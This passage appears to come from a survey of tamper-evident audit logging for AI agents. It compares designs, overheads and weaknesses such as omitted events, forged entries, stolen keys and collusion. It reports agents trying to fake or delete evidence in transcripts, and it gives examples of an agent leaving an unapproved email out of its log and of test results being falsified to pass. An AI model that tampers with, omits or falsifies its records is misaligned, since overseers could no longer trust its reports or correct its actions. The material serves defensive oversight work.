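Their prototype rejected every altered or unauthorised log in 10,000 trials of each attack. They acknowledge that this only confirms the mechanism works as designed, since none of the attackers had stolen a key.

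### Agent nonrepudiation

In computer security, nonrepudiation means that someone cannot later deny having done something. Keita and Homan extend the idea to agents. The company designates the actions that matter, such as file writes or messages. For each one, the record must fix which agent acted, what its inputs and outputs were, and when in the session it acted. If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes any of these, the verifier detects it and locates the altered entry.

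The record must also be complete: no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. Instructing an agent to keep a log does not ensure this. In one implementation, K-Veritas, a server signs an opening entry that fixes the list of designated actions. A program at the agent's tool boundary adds a chained entry before each designated action, and the server signs the final hash. The guarantee covers only actions on the list. If the list includes file writes but not database commands, the agent could delete customer records without leaving an entry.

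*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key's holder signed something from proof that a person intended its effects. Existing systems can prove who held the key, but proving intent is an open problem because the model's reasoning comes between a person's approval and the final command. A manager's signed approval to "clean up the customer database" would not show that they wanted the agent to delete 600 rows.

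### Anchoring a log outside the organisation

If the company keeps the latest hash on its own systems, its administrators may be able to change both the log and the hash. Anchoring means giving the hash to an outside party, such as a time-stamping authority or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They published one 32-byte hash for every 100 events, so at one event per second, an attacker could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds undetected. From measured usage and assumed prices, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

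They recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough. The company in the example could also email the final hash to its outside accountants every night.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring records of agents' messages, tool calls and human approvals. It responds to the attack on Hugging Face, in which investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts. Anchoring shows that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It would have made entries anchored before the tampering harder to rewrite, though it would not have stopped the agents.

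### Write-once storage and separate logging accounts

Most companies can get much of this protection from ordinary cloud services. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date, whereas a hash chain would only detect the deletion. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has a governance mode, in which users with a special permission can remove the lock early, and a compliance mode, in which not even the account's owner can. Compliance mode is safer for evidence, but it also prevents the company from removing personal data it logged by mistake.

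Delivering logs to a separate account protects them too. An agent with full control of its own account might stop new entries, but it could not delete those already delivered.

CloudTrail records requests to AWS services, and its log integrity validation checks whether anyone has changed or removed a log file after delivery. CloudTrail issues signed digest files, each of which contains the hashes of log files and links to the previous digest. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, this relies on AWS, which would be a problem in a dispute with AWS. CloudTrail would be more useful for checking the computing job than for checking the customer records, because it does not log every row that a program inserts into a database.

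### Measured systems and designs

The proposals differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Proposal | Who writes the record | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A ledger outside the harness | Found 64 of 66 alterations; as stored, took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
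| Figuera | The receiving service | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to check it, 467 bytes |
| Rhodes and Kang | A gateway and a recorder | 2.7 ms per run; about 1.1 KB for eight events |
| Zhang, PunkGo | A kernel on the user's computer | Under 1.3 ms per action |
| Keita and Homan | A program at the tool boundary and a signing server | Working software, but no timings for agent logs |
| Brömme | A component outside the agents' environment | Design only |

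Times are medians, except for Rhodes and Kang's, which is an average. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 48 microseconds as added time, but plain logging already took 20, so the actual increase was about 27. Figuera's figures come from a laptop with a simulated log and leave out network delays. Rhodes and Kang's 2.7 ms added 65.9% to a job that took 4.1 ms, but only 4.4% to a batch of 50 parallel actions. Delays this short should hardly slow an agent that works for hours. Setting up the components and controlling the credentials will probably be a bigger burden for a company than the delays.

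### Events that never reach the log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical company that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification, but it lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four.

Zhao proves that signatures alone cannot reveal an action left out of a log. Suppose that in one possible history the agent sent three approved emails, and in another it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any saved hashes are the same in both histories, so a verifier that reads only these cannot tell which one happened. It needs a record that the agent's side does not write and that would show the extra email. One confirmed violation refutes the company's claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence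 that covers every email.

Receipts also cannot show that a record is complete. If an agent uses only services that issue no receipts, its owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A log operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log or submitting receipts to several independent logs.

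When an agent claims it finished a task, a missing receipt usually counts against the agent, because the company has no confirmation that the work happened. Missing entries are more dangerous when the agent claims it did nothing else, because they could hide an action such as deleting another team's files.

### False content at entry

A compromised logging program could discard a real message and anchor a harmless substitute, as Brömme warns.

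Even an outside ledger can record false information. Dai and colleagues built a program that changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model or the harness's record received it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result. But the ledger also recorded the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. A log should therefore record an event as close as possible to where it happens.

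### Stolen and shared keys

A thief with a signing key can produce entries that pass every check. Sello limits the damage by letting a service's key be revoked from a stated time. The owner then rejects any receipt that entered the public log at or after that time. The rule uses the log's clock because a thief could backdate the receipt itself. Receipts forged and logged before the revocation time would still pass.

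When a person and an agent share an account, the gateway's record may not show which of them acted. In Zhao's example, the fourth email came from the agent's account, but a person might have used that account to send it.

### Collusion

A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera partly addresses this by looking for receipts from every service the job should have involved. Copying customer records from an old database to a new one should produce receipts from both, so a false receipt from the new database would have no counterpart from the old one. This check offers little protection if the same administrator controls both signing keys.

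The operator of an outside ledger could also rewrite it. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their ledger exactly. An operator would therefore need the provider's help to falsify the records of those calls. But the provider's copies cover only traffic with the model, so the operator could still falsify the ledger's record of which commands ran.
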